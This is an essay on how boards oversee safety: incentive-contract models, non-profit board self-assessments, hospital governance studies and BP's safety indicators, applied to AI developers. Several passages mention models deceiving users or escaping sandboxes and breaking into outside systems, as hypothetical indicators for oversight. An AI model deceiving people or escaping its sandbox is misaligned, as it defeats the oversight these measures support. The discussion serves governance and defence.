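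They also pointed to practices that fit their account. In fast food, franchise holders typically keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical chain-owned restaurants often get no bonus for sales or profit. Franchise holders own the business and so have a reason to protect its long-term value, which a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might sacrifice to raise current sales. Other explanations are possible, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that a stronger bonus always gets better work.

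### How much a distorted measure costs

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Distortion is easiest to understand when risk is ignored.

The agent again has two tasks, shipping and safety. Each unit of shipping is worth 3 to the company and each unit of safety is worth 4, so the true values are *f* = (3, 4). The company's measure rises by 5 for each unit of shipping and not at all for safety, so *g* = (5, 0). Doing *a* units of either task costs the agent *a*²/2. If the company could pay for true value, she would do 3 units of shipping and 4 of safety. This work would be worth 25 to the company and cost her 12.5, leaving a surplus of 12.5.

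With a bonus of *b* per point on the measure, she does 5*b* units of shipping and no safety. The best rate is the product of the two lists, entry by entry, divided by the squared length of *g*:

*b* = *f*·*g* / |*g*|² = (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / 25 = 0.6

At that rate she does 3 units of shipping, which are worth 9 and cost her 4.5. The surplus is 4.5 out of a possible 12.5, or 36%. This share is the square of the cosine of the angle between *f* and *g*, drawn as arrows. The lengths of the arrows don't affect it, because a company whose measure has a larger scale can pay less per point.

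Adding risk allows a comparison between the two faults. Suppose another measure has the right direction, (3, 4), but is noisy enough to halve the best bonus rate. The surplus is then 6.25, so in this example a company would do better with the noisy measure that covers safety than with the exact one that ignores it.

Baker's kind of model assumes that value and measured output both rise linearly with effort, and that the tasks do not compete, so more shipping does not make safety work harder. It also assumes that the agent does nothing without a bonus and that the company knows *f* and *g*, which it needs to set the best bonus rate. For AI safety, that last assumption is probably the strongest, because researchers disagree about which work reduces risk.

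The two models give different results on whether a bad measure is better than none. In the first, a bonus for shipping alone destroys a value of 20. In the second, the same kind of bonus yields 4.5, compared with zero without a bonus. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what people would do without a bonus and whether the tasks compete for their time. A developer whose staff already care about safety and are short of time before a launch looks more like the first model.

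### Do boards drift towards what they can measure?

The models concern an employee and a bonus. Critics of corporate boards often make a broader argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Directors can see revenue and release dates clearly, and safety only dimly.
2. People put their effort where others judge and reward them.
3. Effort that goes into revenue and releases comes out of safety.
4. Nobody outside the company corrects the balance.
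5. So executives, and eventually the directors who judge them, drift towards revenue and release dates.

Directors have only a dim view of safety through numbers, but they can also use their judgment. In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy model a firm that promises a bonus based partly on its own opinion of the work. No court can enforce such a promise, so the firm keeps it only if the worker's future trust is worth more than the money it would save by breaking it. As long as the firm keeps its promise, its opinion can make up for what a distorted measure leaves out. *Performance Measure Congruity* similarly finds that measures outside a formal contract can help align interests perfectly only if the principal cares enough about the future.

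*Relational Contracts With and Between Agents* (Baldenius and Glover, 2010) discusses the risk that the principal will understate good work to save on pay. One remedy is a bonus pool, in which the firm commits a total in advance and decides only how to divide it. Directors judging a chief executive may instead be too generous, because the bonus is not their own money and they have to keep working with the person. Directors can form a useful opinion of safety work by reading the test reports and talking to the staff, but not from slides alone.

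Stewardship theorists object to the idea that people follow rewards. James Davis, David Schoorman and Lex Donaldson argued in *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997) that some managers identify with their organisation and serve it willingly, and that close control can discourage them. Hwang and Lund likewise write in *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) that a shared purpose, and not only shareholder control, can help limit agency costs. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model already allows for such motives, since the agent gives her first 10 units of effort without reward.

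Many people at AI developers do seem to care about safety, but that concern does not determine how fast to release. An executive who accepts Anthropic's argument against a developer pausing alone can press for an early release in good faith. The stewardship objection gives good reason to doubt that such an executive is chasing a bonus, but priorities might still shift towards meeting release dates.

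Revenue and safety compete for effort in some kinds of work but not others. A tool that detects when a model deceives its users may also make the product more reliable, in which case a team that wants to sell the product will gladly build it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a bonus for one task can encourage another if doing the first makes the second easier. But someone who spends the last two weeks before a launch on one more dangerous-capability test can't spend them fixing the product, and a failed test could delay the launch.

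The usual answer to the claim that nobody outside corrects the balance is that directors care about their reputations, but reputation depends on what outsiders find out. Fama and Jensen argued that outside directors want to be known as experts in control, since most of them hold important posts elsewhere and would lose standing if a company failed on their watch. A director such as Christiano, who made his name in safety research, presumably has much to lose among other researchers. In Fama and Jensen's account, the public sign of failure is a takeover. A board that lets staff skip safety tests may produce no such sign for years, and the 2023 dismissal at OpenAI showed directors that they can lose their seats if they step in. It is hard to say whether directors worry more about their reputations or their seats.

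According to this argument, a board is likely to drift when its directors have little expertise, launches are close together and board papers stay secret. The argument can't be used to estimate how far the board will drift. A board could remove much of the pressure to drift by changing any one of these conditions.

### One objective or several

Some economists would say the trouble starts earlier, when a company gives its directors more than one goal. Michael Jensen argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that a manager who has to maximise several things at once has no way to choose when they conflict, and so in effect has no objective. He wanted companies to maximise their long-run market value. His claim fits the idea that *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) identifies as central to his work, that people in organisations pursue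 their own aims and that the resulting conflicts are costly. A manager with several goals can nearly always use one of them to justify what he already wanted to do.

Suppose a release today would score 10 for profit and 5 for safety, while a release next month would score 7 and 9. The company should release today if a point of safety is worth less than 0.75 points of profit, and wait if it is worth more. If the board has never set an exchange rate between the two, an executive can defend either date. Directors of public benefit corporations, who have to balance several interests, are in a similar position.

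One reply is that a board can rank its goals or set limits without reducing everything to profit. "Earn as much as possible, provided that safety scores at least 8" is a clear instruction, and here it means waiting a month. OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety and security decisions works similarly. Jensen's argument holds against unranked goals but is much weaker against ranked ones. The board still has to know whether safety really scores 8, though, and if nobody can measure that, the executive has as much freedom as under a vague goal.

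Another reply is that market value leaves out too much. Jensen accepted that maximising it serves society only if companies bear the costs they impose on others, and he left that problem to governments. Imagine a company worth $1 trillion that runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. Its shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion, while the expected damage is $100 billion. A board that sought only to maximise market value would take far too much risk, even if it measured everything well.

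Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), added that shareholders care about more than money. They may want a company to avoid a harm that they could not later repair with their dividends. This view keeps Jensen's single objective but makes it much harder to measure than a share price.

### Paying executives for safety

A board that worries about drift could make part of the chief executive's pay depend on safety. Whether this helps depends on the safety score, as extending the example with *f* = (3, 4) shows. Under the existing bonus, the agent does 3 units of shipping and no safety work. If the board adds a score that rises by 5 for each unit of real safety work and pays 0.8 per point, the agent also does 4 units of safety work. The company then gets the whole surplus of 12.5, including 8 from safety.

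Now suppose that the score rises by 1 for each unit of safety work and by 3 for each unit of useless paperwork. The best bonus rate is then 0.4. At that rate the agent does 0.4 units of safety work and 1.2 of paperwork, and the bonus adds only 0.8 of the possible 8. If the paperwork also took time away from safety work she would have done without a bonus, the bonus could do harm. The standard warning about trusting such a score is BP, whose injury rates were falling before its 2005 refinery explosion.

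Basing bonuses on real outcomes avoids relying on paperwork, but outcomes are a noisy measure of how careful executives were. If a company held back bonuses for ten years and cancelled them after a serious accident, most careless executives would still be paid in full, because such a rare event would seldom happen within that time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's results suggest that, before adding a safety bonus, a board could weaken the bonuses for revenue and release dates, so that people give up less pay when they spend time on safety. It could also separate the jobs. In their model, a company should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong bonuses, and the poorly measured ones to another, with weak bonuses or none. At a developer, the sales team could earn commissions while the people who test for dangerous capabilities receive a fixed salary. The chief executive's job cannot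 be divided this way because it includes responsibility for both. The same reasoning about bonuses applies to directors, who will find it easier to vote for a delay if their pay does not depend on the share price.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat rules as a substitute for bonuses when performance is hard to measure. A board that cannot reward good testing can still forbid any release until an independent reviewer has seen the results. An executive then gains less by cutting the testing short.

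The board can also choose a different executive. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, shows that a firm can do best by hiring a manager who cares especially about what it measures badly and tying pay strongly to what it measures well. He uses this to explain why companies committed to environmental and social goals often tie little pay to those goals but hire chief executives who believe in them. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) adds that a mission-focused firm with strong profit incentives is not necessarily insincere, since those incentives may offset a manager's own enthusiasm for the mission.

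The approach relies on the board's ability to tell which candidates are really committed to safety, when every candidate has reason to say they are. It also makes executive pay a poor measure of the board's oversight for outsiders. A board that pays no safety bonus may have chosen its chief executive for her caution, while a large bonus may reward her for completing paperwork.

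## How boards of non-profit organisations assess themselves

Non-profit boards, which cannot judge their work by profits or a share price, have assessed themselves for decades. They typically fill in a questionnaire and discuss the answers. This can help directors find weaknesses, but outsiders need some reason to believe what directors say about themselves. Hospitals provide the hardest test of these self-assessments, because researchers can compare directors' opinions with measures of the quality of care.

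### From questionnaire to action plan

Directors usually begin a self-assessment by marking how strongly they agree with each statement on a shared list, such as "Board meetings are well managed", and adding comments. With McKinsey's *Nonprofit Board Self Assessment Tool*, an administrator compiles the answers into an anonymous summary for the board to discuss. The short form takes about five minutes. McKinsey regards the scores as a rough "temperature" taking and typically finds the anonymous comments as helpful as the ratings.

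*The Governance Self-Assessment Checklist* (Gill, Flynn and Reissing, 2005) describes a longer questionnaire, with 144 statements that take 30 to 40 minutes to answer. Directors rate each statement from 0 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and the score for a theme is the average rating of its statements. The board gets a report with its score on each theme, its seven highest-rated statements and its fourteen lowest-rated. The report also compares the directors' answers with the chief executive's, which can start a useful argument. One participant in the study commented that the differences "accurately reflect our internal struggle".

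An average can hide disagreement among directors. Suppose the seven directors on each of two boards rate the statement "We see safety test results early enough to act on them". The ratings are 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 on the first board, and 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1 on the second. Both boards average about 3.7, but two members of the second board think the results come too late. If those two sit on the safety committee, they are probably right, and the other five have not noticed the problem. Anonymity makes it easier for the two to be honest, but it also prevents their colleagues from seeing that the low ratings came from the best-informed directors.

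After the discussion, the board should agree on an action plan that says what will change, who is responsible and when the directors will check whether it has happened. A board that gets its papers too late might require them ten days before each meeting and check the delivery dates six months later. If nobody checks, the same complaint can come up every year.

Some boards bring in an outside facilitator, who can interview directors individually and pass on criticism that directors would not give the chair directly. NCVO's *Governance in Focus* (2025) uses data from facilitated sessions in which British voluntary organisations rated themselves from 1 to 10 on eight principles. NHSBT, the public body that runs England's blood donation service, uses a questionnaire in most years and an outside firm every third year. The latest questionnaire, in December 2025, had a response rate of 94%. Facilitators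 are more independent than directors, but the board normally hires them, so those who want to be hired again have some reason to soften their criticism.

### The Board Self-Assessment Questionnaire

One of the best-studied instruments is the Board Self-Assessment Questionnaire, or BSAQ. Jackson and Holland (1998), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Nonprofit Boards*, tested it on 623 board members from 34 non-profits. It covers 65 practices that a panel of experts had picked out as either very effective or very ineffective, and it groups the answers into six areas of competence:

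| Area | What a board that is strong in it does |
|---|---|
| Contextual | Takes the organisation's history and values into account |
| Educational | Makes sure that members understand the organisation and their own role |
| Interpersonal | Works well as a group |
| Analytical | Examines complicated problems from several sides |
| Political | Keeps good relations with the groups that the organisation depends on |
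| Strategic | Plans for the organisation's future |

For a board that oversees safety commitments, the analytical and educational areas probably matter most, because directors have to understand test results before they can question them. Scores in the other areas could even be misleading, since a board that never argues with its chief executive might score very highly for working well as a group.

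Jackson and Holland examined the questionnaire's reliability, validity and sensitivity (its ability to detect real differences between boards). As evidence of validity, they found that scores on the six areas correlated with the organisations' financial performance. This is reasonable evidence for a small charity, which can do little good if it runs out of money, but it would be poor evidence for an AI developer, which could skip safety tests without hurting its finances.

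Researchers often check reliability by asking whether answers on the same theme go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is:

*α* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between the answers to any two of them. A correlation of 1 means that the answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. Gill and his co-authors reported an alpha of 0.90 for a 15-statement short version of their checklist. With 15 questions, an average correlation of about 0.38 is enough to produce this alpha, so adding questions can make a questionnaire look very consistent even when any two answers are only loosely related. A high alpha also does not show that the answers are accurate.

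Gill and colleagues compared directors' answers at 27 Canadian non-profits with ratings of each organisation's effectiveness by someone at a funder or partner agency. The boards' overall scores for their own governance correlated with these outside ratings at 0.77, and the chief executives' scores correlated at 0.56. Because the sample was small, the true correlation for the boards could plausibly lie between about 0.55 and 0.89. Even 0.55 would be a respectable correlation, so the result counts against dismissing self-assessment as self-praise.

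But the organisations had volunteered for the study and had named their own observers. The observers also rated the organisation rather than its board. Someone at a funder who sees a busy, solvent charity will probably rate it well without knowing whether its directors ever question management.

The scores for different themes also moved together so closely that one underlying factor accounted for 71% of the variation between boards. This may be because boards that are good at one thing are usually good at everything, or because directors form a general impression of their board and mark every theme accordingly. In the second case, a good score for risk management would be little evidence that the board manages risk well. Directors still marked some themes higher than others, giving an average of 4.17 out of 5 for the board's culture but only 3.80 for monitoring performance and 3.78 for managing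 risk. The lowest average, 3.39, was for developing the board itself, which included recruiting and training members.

### BoardSource and the governance codes

BoardSource, an American organisation that trains non-profit leaders, has offered a self-assessment for more than 30 years. *Using Self-Assessments to Improve Board Performance and Build Nonprofit Capacity* (Carman and Millesen, 2023) analysed the answers of 2,668 directors and chief executives from 156 non-profits. The 66 questions in the analysis covered nine areas, including mission, strategy, financial oversight and supervision of the chief executive.

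Small scoring decisions can matter greatly in such a tool. In this analysis, "poor" counted as 1, "fair" as 2 and "don't know" as 3. A board therefore scored higher when a director did not know whether it monitored a programme than when a director had checked and found the monitoring only fair. For a board that oversees safety, "I don't know" is one of the most worrying answers a director can give, and the assessment should count it separately.

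BoardSource also surveys boards across the United States. According to its *Survey collection*, chief executives and board chairs answered the latest edition online between June and August 2026. Anyone leading a non-profit could take part, so people who already cared about governance were probably more likely to answer. The first results cover topics such as board size, term limits, committees and recruitment. In 2015, BoardSource asked chief executives and chairs to grade their boards, and the average was a B-minus. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey* (2026), boards in the previous edition rated themselves strongest in oversight and in keeping to the mission, which is encouraging only if boards can tell good oversight from bad.

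In Britain, the Good Governance Steering Group's voluntary *Charity Governance Code* (2025) recommends that charity boards review their own performance, ideally every year, along with that of the chair and the individual trustees (the charity's directors). It also recommends that large charities have an external evaluation every three years. According to ICAEW's *Charity Governance Code revamp urges reflection on board behaviours* (2025), the latest revision, published in November 2025, moved away from prescribing procedures and towards encouraging boards to reflect on how effective they are.

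The Code also recommends that charities explain their evaluation process in the annual report, but not that they publish the findings. Readers may therefore learn that a consultant reviewed the board but not what problems the consultant found. The Good Governance Steering Group believes that a charity that met the Code's principles would give outsiders "strong assurance" that it is well governed. This seems too confident, because much of the evidence that the Code suggests consists of policies, registers and role descriptions, which a charity can produce without using. Other items are more useful, especially minutes that record the reasons for decisions and papers that show how indicators have changed over time.

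In New Zealand, every registered charity must review its governance procedures at least every three years and tell the regulator when it has finished (Charities Services, *Governance review requirements*, 2026). Each charity chooses its own method, and a small one may simply hold a discussion. The regulator can count completed reviews but can't tell from the count whether any of them led to an improvement.

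### Do better boards run better organisations?

Self-assessment would be more convincing if the practices it rewards made organisations better at their jobs. To test this, researchers need a measure of how well a non-profit does its job, and people often disagree about that. In *Multiple Constituencies and the Social Construction of Nonprofit Organization Effectiveness* (1997), Robert Herman and David Renz compared how groups such as directors, managers and funders judged the same organisations, and found that their judgments often differed. Herman and Renz concluded that effectiveness is largely a judgment people construct, and that each group may construct it differently.

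Assessing an AI developer raises the same difficulty. An investor might consider it well run because its revenue has doubled, while a safety researcher who knows that it shortened its tests might consider it badly run. But their disagreement does not prove that there is no fact to discover, because whether a safeguard stops a given attack does not depend on what the investor thinks. Herman and Renz's argument applies better to questions about which goals matter than to questions about whether something worked.

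Studies have nevertheless found that well-regarded organisations tend to have well-regarded boards. Herman, Renz and Richard Heimovics found that more effective boards used more of the practices experts recommend, according to a research review by Gill and his co-authors. In *Exploring the Association Between Board and Organizational Performance in Nonprofit Organizations* (2005), William Brown surveyed directors and executives about the six areas the BSAQ covers. Respondents who judged their organisations to be high performers also reported stronger boards in every area, and the link was especially distinctive for how well the board worked as a group.

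When the same people rate both the board and the organisation, some of the correlation may come from their mood. Suppose a director's rating of the board equals its true quality plus a general fondness for the place, and her rating of the organisation equals its true quality plus the same fondness. If the two true qualities have nothing to do with each other, and fondness varies as much between raters as each true quality does between organisations, the ratings will still correlate at:

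1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

An American study of 16 organisations serving adults with developmental disabilities (Green and Griesinger, 1996) used external evaluators and accreditation results to measure performance. It found that some board activities, including planning and programme monitoring, were associated with better performance. Chief executives' ratings of the board predicted performance better than the board's own ratings did. Sixteen organisations are too few to settle the matter, but the finding suggests that a board should not be the only judge of its work.

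Even with outside measures, a correlation between a board's quality and its charity's success can't show which came first. A successful charity can attract able directors, and a rich one can afford retreats, consultants and a written strategy. Carman and Millesen allowed for revenue and found that boards that formally evaluated the chief executive rated themselves higher in all nine areas. More financial and ethical controls went with higher self-ratings in only two areas, financial oversight and the soundness of the board's policies. Higher revenue also predicted higher self-ratings in all nine areas. The boards of well-funded charities may be better, or their directors may take credit for the money.

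Holland and Jackson came closest to testing cause and effect. They worked with one group of boards on development activities and compared them with a group that had no such help. The first group's BSAQ scores improved significantly, though they thought the gains would last only if the activities became a regular part of the board's work. Since the BSAQ measured the improvement, part of the gain may have come from directors learning which practices the experts approve of.

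### What chairs of poor hospitals believed

Hospitals offer a much better test because outsiders can measure much of what they achieve, even though many are non-profits and their main goal is not financial. Process-of-care scores record how often patients received the treatments that guidelines recommend. Risk-adjusted mortality compares deaths after allowing for how ill the patients were when they arrived.

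In *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (2010), Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein surveyed the board chairs of about 1,000 American non-profit hospitals. Fewer than half of the boards counted quality of care among their top two priorities, and only a minority had received training in it. Jha and Epstein then compared the chairs' opinions with the hospitals' scores on national quality measures. Among the low-performing hospitals, 58% of chairs believed their hospital's quality was better or much better than that of the typical American hospital, and none thought it was worse.

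An outsider can therefore learn little from a chair's favourable opinion. Suppose a hospital is equally likely to be a high or a low performer. Even if every chair of a high-performing hospital claimed that their hospital was better than typical, hearing the claim would raise the probability that this hospital was a high performer only to 1 / (1 + 0.58), or about 63%. An admission of poor quality would have been much more informative, but no chair of a low-performing hospital made one.

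The chairs probably believed what they said, since a director who meets dedicated doctors and hears reassuring reports has little reason to suspect that a nearby hospital does better. But hospitals' scores on these measures were public, so a chair could have checked. Directors of AI developers have no comparable score. They may be more alert to safety than the hospital chairs were to quality, especially if they joined the board because they cared about safety, but they would have more trouble discovering that they were wrong.

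### Which hospital board practices go with better care

Other researchers have looked at what hospital boards do and not at how they rate themselves. In 2009 Jiang and colleagues compared the practices that executives at 490 American hospitals reported with each hospital's care and mortality scores. The systematic review *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* gives the results, with a lower mortality score being better:

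| Board practice | Recommended care, with and without the practice | Mortality score, with and without the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Has a quality committee | 83.8% and 80.2% | 6.2 and 7.9 |
| Puts quality on the meeting agenda | 83.2% and 78.5% | 6.5 and 8.6 |
| Sets strategic goals for quality | 82.8% and 80.3% | 6.6 and 7.9 |
| Ties executives' evaluations to quality and safety | 83.1% and 80.4% | 6.6 and 7.6 |
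| Gets reports on corrective action after adverse events | 82.5% and 81.8% | 7.0 and 6.6 |

The first four practices were associated with significantly better scores, but reports on corrective action were not. This is awkward because learning that a problem has been fixed is central to oversight. The practice may still be valuable. If nearly every board gets such reports, their effect will be hard to detect in a survey, and hospitals with more accidents have more corrective action to report. The reports may also reassure directors without showing them whether the fix worked.

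The Governance Institute, which sells services to hospital boards, tested a much longer list. It compared survey answers from 540 boards, which together oversaw 763 hospitals, with the hospitals' scores in a federal payment programme. Of 95 practices, 27 correlated with a better overall score or better component scores for care or clinical outcomes. If the institute used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce up to about five correlations for each measure, or perhaps fourteen across all three. Chance therefore doesn't explain all 27, but some of these practices probably don't matter, and the list doesn't show which.

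*Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance* (2015) examines how a board might affect patients. Directors don't treat anyone, so they can only affect care through managers and staff. Tsai, Jha and colleagues surveyed hospitals in the United States and England about their boards and about how front-line managers worked, such as how they set targets and monitored results. The sample contained 103 acute hospitals, with an average management score of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Healthcare Finance News. Hospitals that provided better care also had better management.

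Hospitals were better managed where the board did more about quality. Relias Media reports that hospitals whose boards scored above the median scored 2.98 for management, against 2.70 for the rest. Where boards paid close attention to quality, managers monitored it better, and where boards used clinical measures well, managers were more likely to set targets effectively. An increase of one standard deviation in the board's score was associated with an increase of 0.297 standard deviations in the management score. If that figure were a simple correlation, differences between boards would account for about 9% of the variation in management scores.

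This modest link is consistent with the wider research. *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals, describes the association between board engagement and quality of care as generally small but significant. Some of the association may arise because good managers persuade their boards to take quality seriously.

Hospital boards do not always reward what they say they value. The Incidental Economist's *Quality in the board room* reports Jha's finding that high-quality hospitals were twice as likely to emphasise quality when evaluating the chief executive. It also describes research by Karen Joynt and colleagues, who found no relationship between chief executives' pay and clinical quality. Pay was higher at hospitals with more advanced technology and more satisfied patients. Directors can see both of these more easily than they can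 see whether patients received the right treatment, which fits Glaeser's account of non-profit boards.

### What a board without an outside score can use

An AI developer's board could adopt several of the hospital practices now, without an agreed measure of safety. It could put safety on every agenda, give a committee time to study it, train the directors and make safety part of the chief executive's evaluation. An AI developer may benefit less from these practices than a hospital does, though. A hospital's quality committee can track infection rates after it changes a procedure and learn whether the change helped. A safety committee that approves a new safeguard against a rare disaster may never find out whether it helped, so the committee could learn much less from the same number of meetings.

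Board practices that rely on comparison with other organisations transfer poorly to AI developers. In Jiang's study, hospitals did better when their boards used a dashboard, a page of key figures, that combined internal data with national benchmarks. A developer can report internal data, such as overdue tests and unresolved incidents, but it has no national average for the strength of its safeguards. Its directors could see overdue tests fall from nine to four without knowing whether a careful company would have any.

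A board can check its directors' beliefs against facts inside the company. Before a review, each director could write down how many required tests the staff skipped before the last release, when the board first saw the results, and whether the monitors were running during the latest risky evaluation. A facilitator would then compare the answers with the company's records. If six of seven directors think no tests were skipped and the records show that three were, the board learns that most of its directors were wrong about the testing, which a question about how well it challenges management would not have revealed. The exercise would test what directors know, not whether the models are safe. Directors could also cram for it, though reading the safety files to do so would make them better informed.

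People outside the board should rate it too. In the study of disability organisations, the chief executive was a better judge of the board than the directors were, but at an AI developer the board is supposed to check the chief executive's promises, so the chief executive might well prefer an undemanding board. The staff who run safety tests can better judge whether their warnings reach the directors and what happens next. Their ratings would need to be anonymous and go straight to the facilitator. At OpenAI, the Foundation's board would be a poor outside judge of the commercial company's board, because the two overlap and many directors would be rating themselves.

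Researchers can also observe board meetings, though this is more expensive. Jones, Pomeroy and colleagues spent 30 months studying 15 English healthcare organisations for *How do hospital boards govern for quality improvement?* (2017). They conducted 65 interviews with board members, observed 60 hours of board meetings and read board papers and minutes. That is only about four hours of meetings per organisation, and directors may behave better when observed. But an observer can notice that nobody asked about a worrying figure in the board papers, while a questionnaire will reveal the omission only if a director noticed it too.

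Directors will write fewer honest comments if they expect investors, journalists and opposing lawyers to read them. NHSBT includes a paper on its review in the board papers on its website. A developer could keep the comments private and publish the response rate, the facilitator's name, the number of "don't know" answers on each safety question and the actions the board agreed to take. A year later, it could publish which of those actions it had completed.

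## Safety indicators and how they mislead boards

Directors can ask management for regular safety figures instead of relying on their own impressions. Oil companies have collected such figures for decades, and BP's were improving in the years before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005.

A lagging indicator counts actual failures, such as injuries or escapes of flammable gas, when it is too late to prevent them. A leading indicator, such as the percentage of equipment overdue for inspection, tracks the safeguards that are supposed to prevent failures. It can give a warning, but only if the safeguard does prevent the failure, and a valve that passed its inspection last week can still break.

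Britain's workplace safety regulator therefore proposed using leading and lagging indicators together, which it called "dual assurance", according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). An AI developer could apply the idea to the sandboxes in which it tests models. The leading indicator might be the percentage of sandboxes that staff had tried to break out of in the past month, and the lagging indicator the number of times a model got out. If staff test every sandbox and models still get out, the tests are missing some weaknesses.

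### Why quiet years prove little

Suppose a disaster has the same probability *p* every year and the years are independent. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large *p* could be before that chance falls below 5%, and call the answer the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Years without a disaster | 95% upper bound on the yearly probability |
|---|---|
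| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |

A company with a 63% chance of disaster each year would still get through three years without one about one time in twenty, so three quiet years alone can't rule out a risk that high. The 63% is an upper bound, not an estimate, and hardly anyone would think the company's risk for the next year was really 63%. Engineers may have good reasons to think the risk is far lower, but three quiet years add very little to those reasons.

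Years without an incident are also weak evidence of whether the yearly risk is small or twice as large, as it might be under an idle board rather than a diligent one. Five such years in a row are only about 1.05 times as likely at a yearly risk of 1% as at 2%. An observer who initially considered the two risks equally likely would need about 290 years without an incident to become 95% sure that the risk was 1%.

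Pooling several companies' records helps a little. Five developers with three years each without an incident have 15 such years between them, which lowers the upper bound to 18%, but only if all five run the same risk. A board can't assume that if it wants to know whether its own company is more careless than the others.

A long period without accidents may also make one more likely. The BP panel warned that during such a period staff can stop fearing accidents, forget what their safety systems are for, and begin to accept departures from safe procedures.

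### Injury rates at BP's refineries

The Texas City explosion also injured more than 170 people. The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent inquiry into how the company oversaw safety at its American refineries. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired the resulting panel, usually known as the Baker Panel. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, surveyed the workforce, and had technical consultants review the refineries. Under its charter, the panel was not to assign blame for the explosion, so its findings concern how BP managed danger in general.

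Refineries distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and similar faults, which can cause an explosion that kills many people at once. Before 2005, BP, like other companies, judged its process safety mainly by injury rates.

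A common injury rate is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours of work, which is roughly what 100 employees work in a year. A refinery with 2,000 employees and 40 injuries would have a rate of 2. A fall to 20 injuries would halve the rate and would probably not be due to luck, but the avoided injuries might all have been falls and strained backs. An explosion that happens once in 50 years would not affect the rate in the other 49, so the rate is a distorted measure of explosion risk.

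BP had some better figures, having increased its monitoring of overdue inspections and leaks between 2001 and 2003. But the Baker Panel concluded that BP apparently "did not understand or accept" what its process-safety data indicated about the risk of a major accident. Adding leading indicators to a board's papers may therefore achieve little unless someone decides in advance which values should make the company act.

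### What reached BP's board

A committee of outside directors oversaw all of BP's non-financial risks and received annual safety reports from management. The reports for 1999 to 2005 described risks to the condition of BP's plants and the action management proposed. But BP combined its refineries' figures as it passed them up the company, so the refining and marketing division's formal reports no longer showed each refinery separately.

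Combining figures from several refineries can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose four refineries each have 2% of their inspections overdue and a fifth has 22%. If all five have the same number of inspections, the overall figure is 6%, which would satisfy a board that had set a limit of 10%.

The Baker Panel wrote that BP's board had monitored process safety using information from management, and that there appeared to be a "substantial gulf" between the actual performance of BP's safety systems and the company's view of it. The panel faulted the board for not ensuring that management put an effective system in place, though it judged the directors against best practice, not the law. It was also working with hindsight, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were. But it found serious weaknesses at all five refineries, not only at Texas City, where the explosion happened, so hindsight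 about that accident can't explain everything it found.

The panel also doubted the raw numbers. BP counted "high potential" incidents, which could probably have become major ones. These should be more common than major incidents, but two refineries reported fewer of them. The table gives totals for 2000 to 2005 and the share of operators who agreed or tended to agree that workers generally didn't bother to report minor process incidents and near misses.

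| Refinery | High-potential incidents | Major incidents | Operators who thought workers didn't report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carson | 11 | 6 | 35% |
| Cherry Point | 5 | 1 | 18% |
| Texas City | 5 | 14 | 47% |
| Toledo | 29 | 6 | 44% |
| Whiting | 9 | 18 | 37% |

A board that ranked the refineries from fewest to most high-potential incidents would have put Texas City joint first and Toledo last. Toledo's larger count may reflect better reporting, more danger, or both, and many of its operators thought that even minor incidents there went unreported. Some employees probably kept quiet because they feared discipline. At Texas City, BP's investigators found that people saw small fires as a fact of life, so many fires probably went unreported.

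The Baker Panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report to it annually on the company's progress. The panel also wanted the board to report publicly on that progress and on process safety. A monitor who reports to the directors can tell them things that management would leave out. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board separately called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, who would better understand the monitor's reports.

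### Four tiers of warning

The panel also wanted the industry to agree on a common set of process-safety indicators. In April 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, published such a set for refineries and chemical plants, called Recommended Practice 754. It has four tiers, and an AI developer could build something similar.

| Tier | At a refinery | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
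|---|---|---|
| 1 | A leak with serious consequences, such as a death or a large fire | A model breaks into an outside system and does damage |
| 2 | A smaller leak | A model gets out of its sandbox without doing damage |
| 3 | A near miss that tests the safety systems, such as a relief valve having to open | A safeguard blocks a model's attempt to get out |
| 4 | Weak routine work, such as overdue inspections | Overdue safety tests or unmonitored training runs |

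The lower tiers contain many more events, so directors can see a trend in them within months instead of decades. That trend reflects the risk of a disaster only if small failures share some causes with disasters. A refinery that stops small leaks by replacing old pipes has probably made a large leak less likely too, but it may have done nothing about a faulty alarm.

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killing 11 people. Managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. The following year, Transocean told its shareholders that by its statistical measures 2010 had been its best year for safety.

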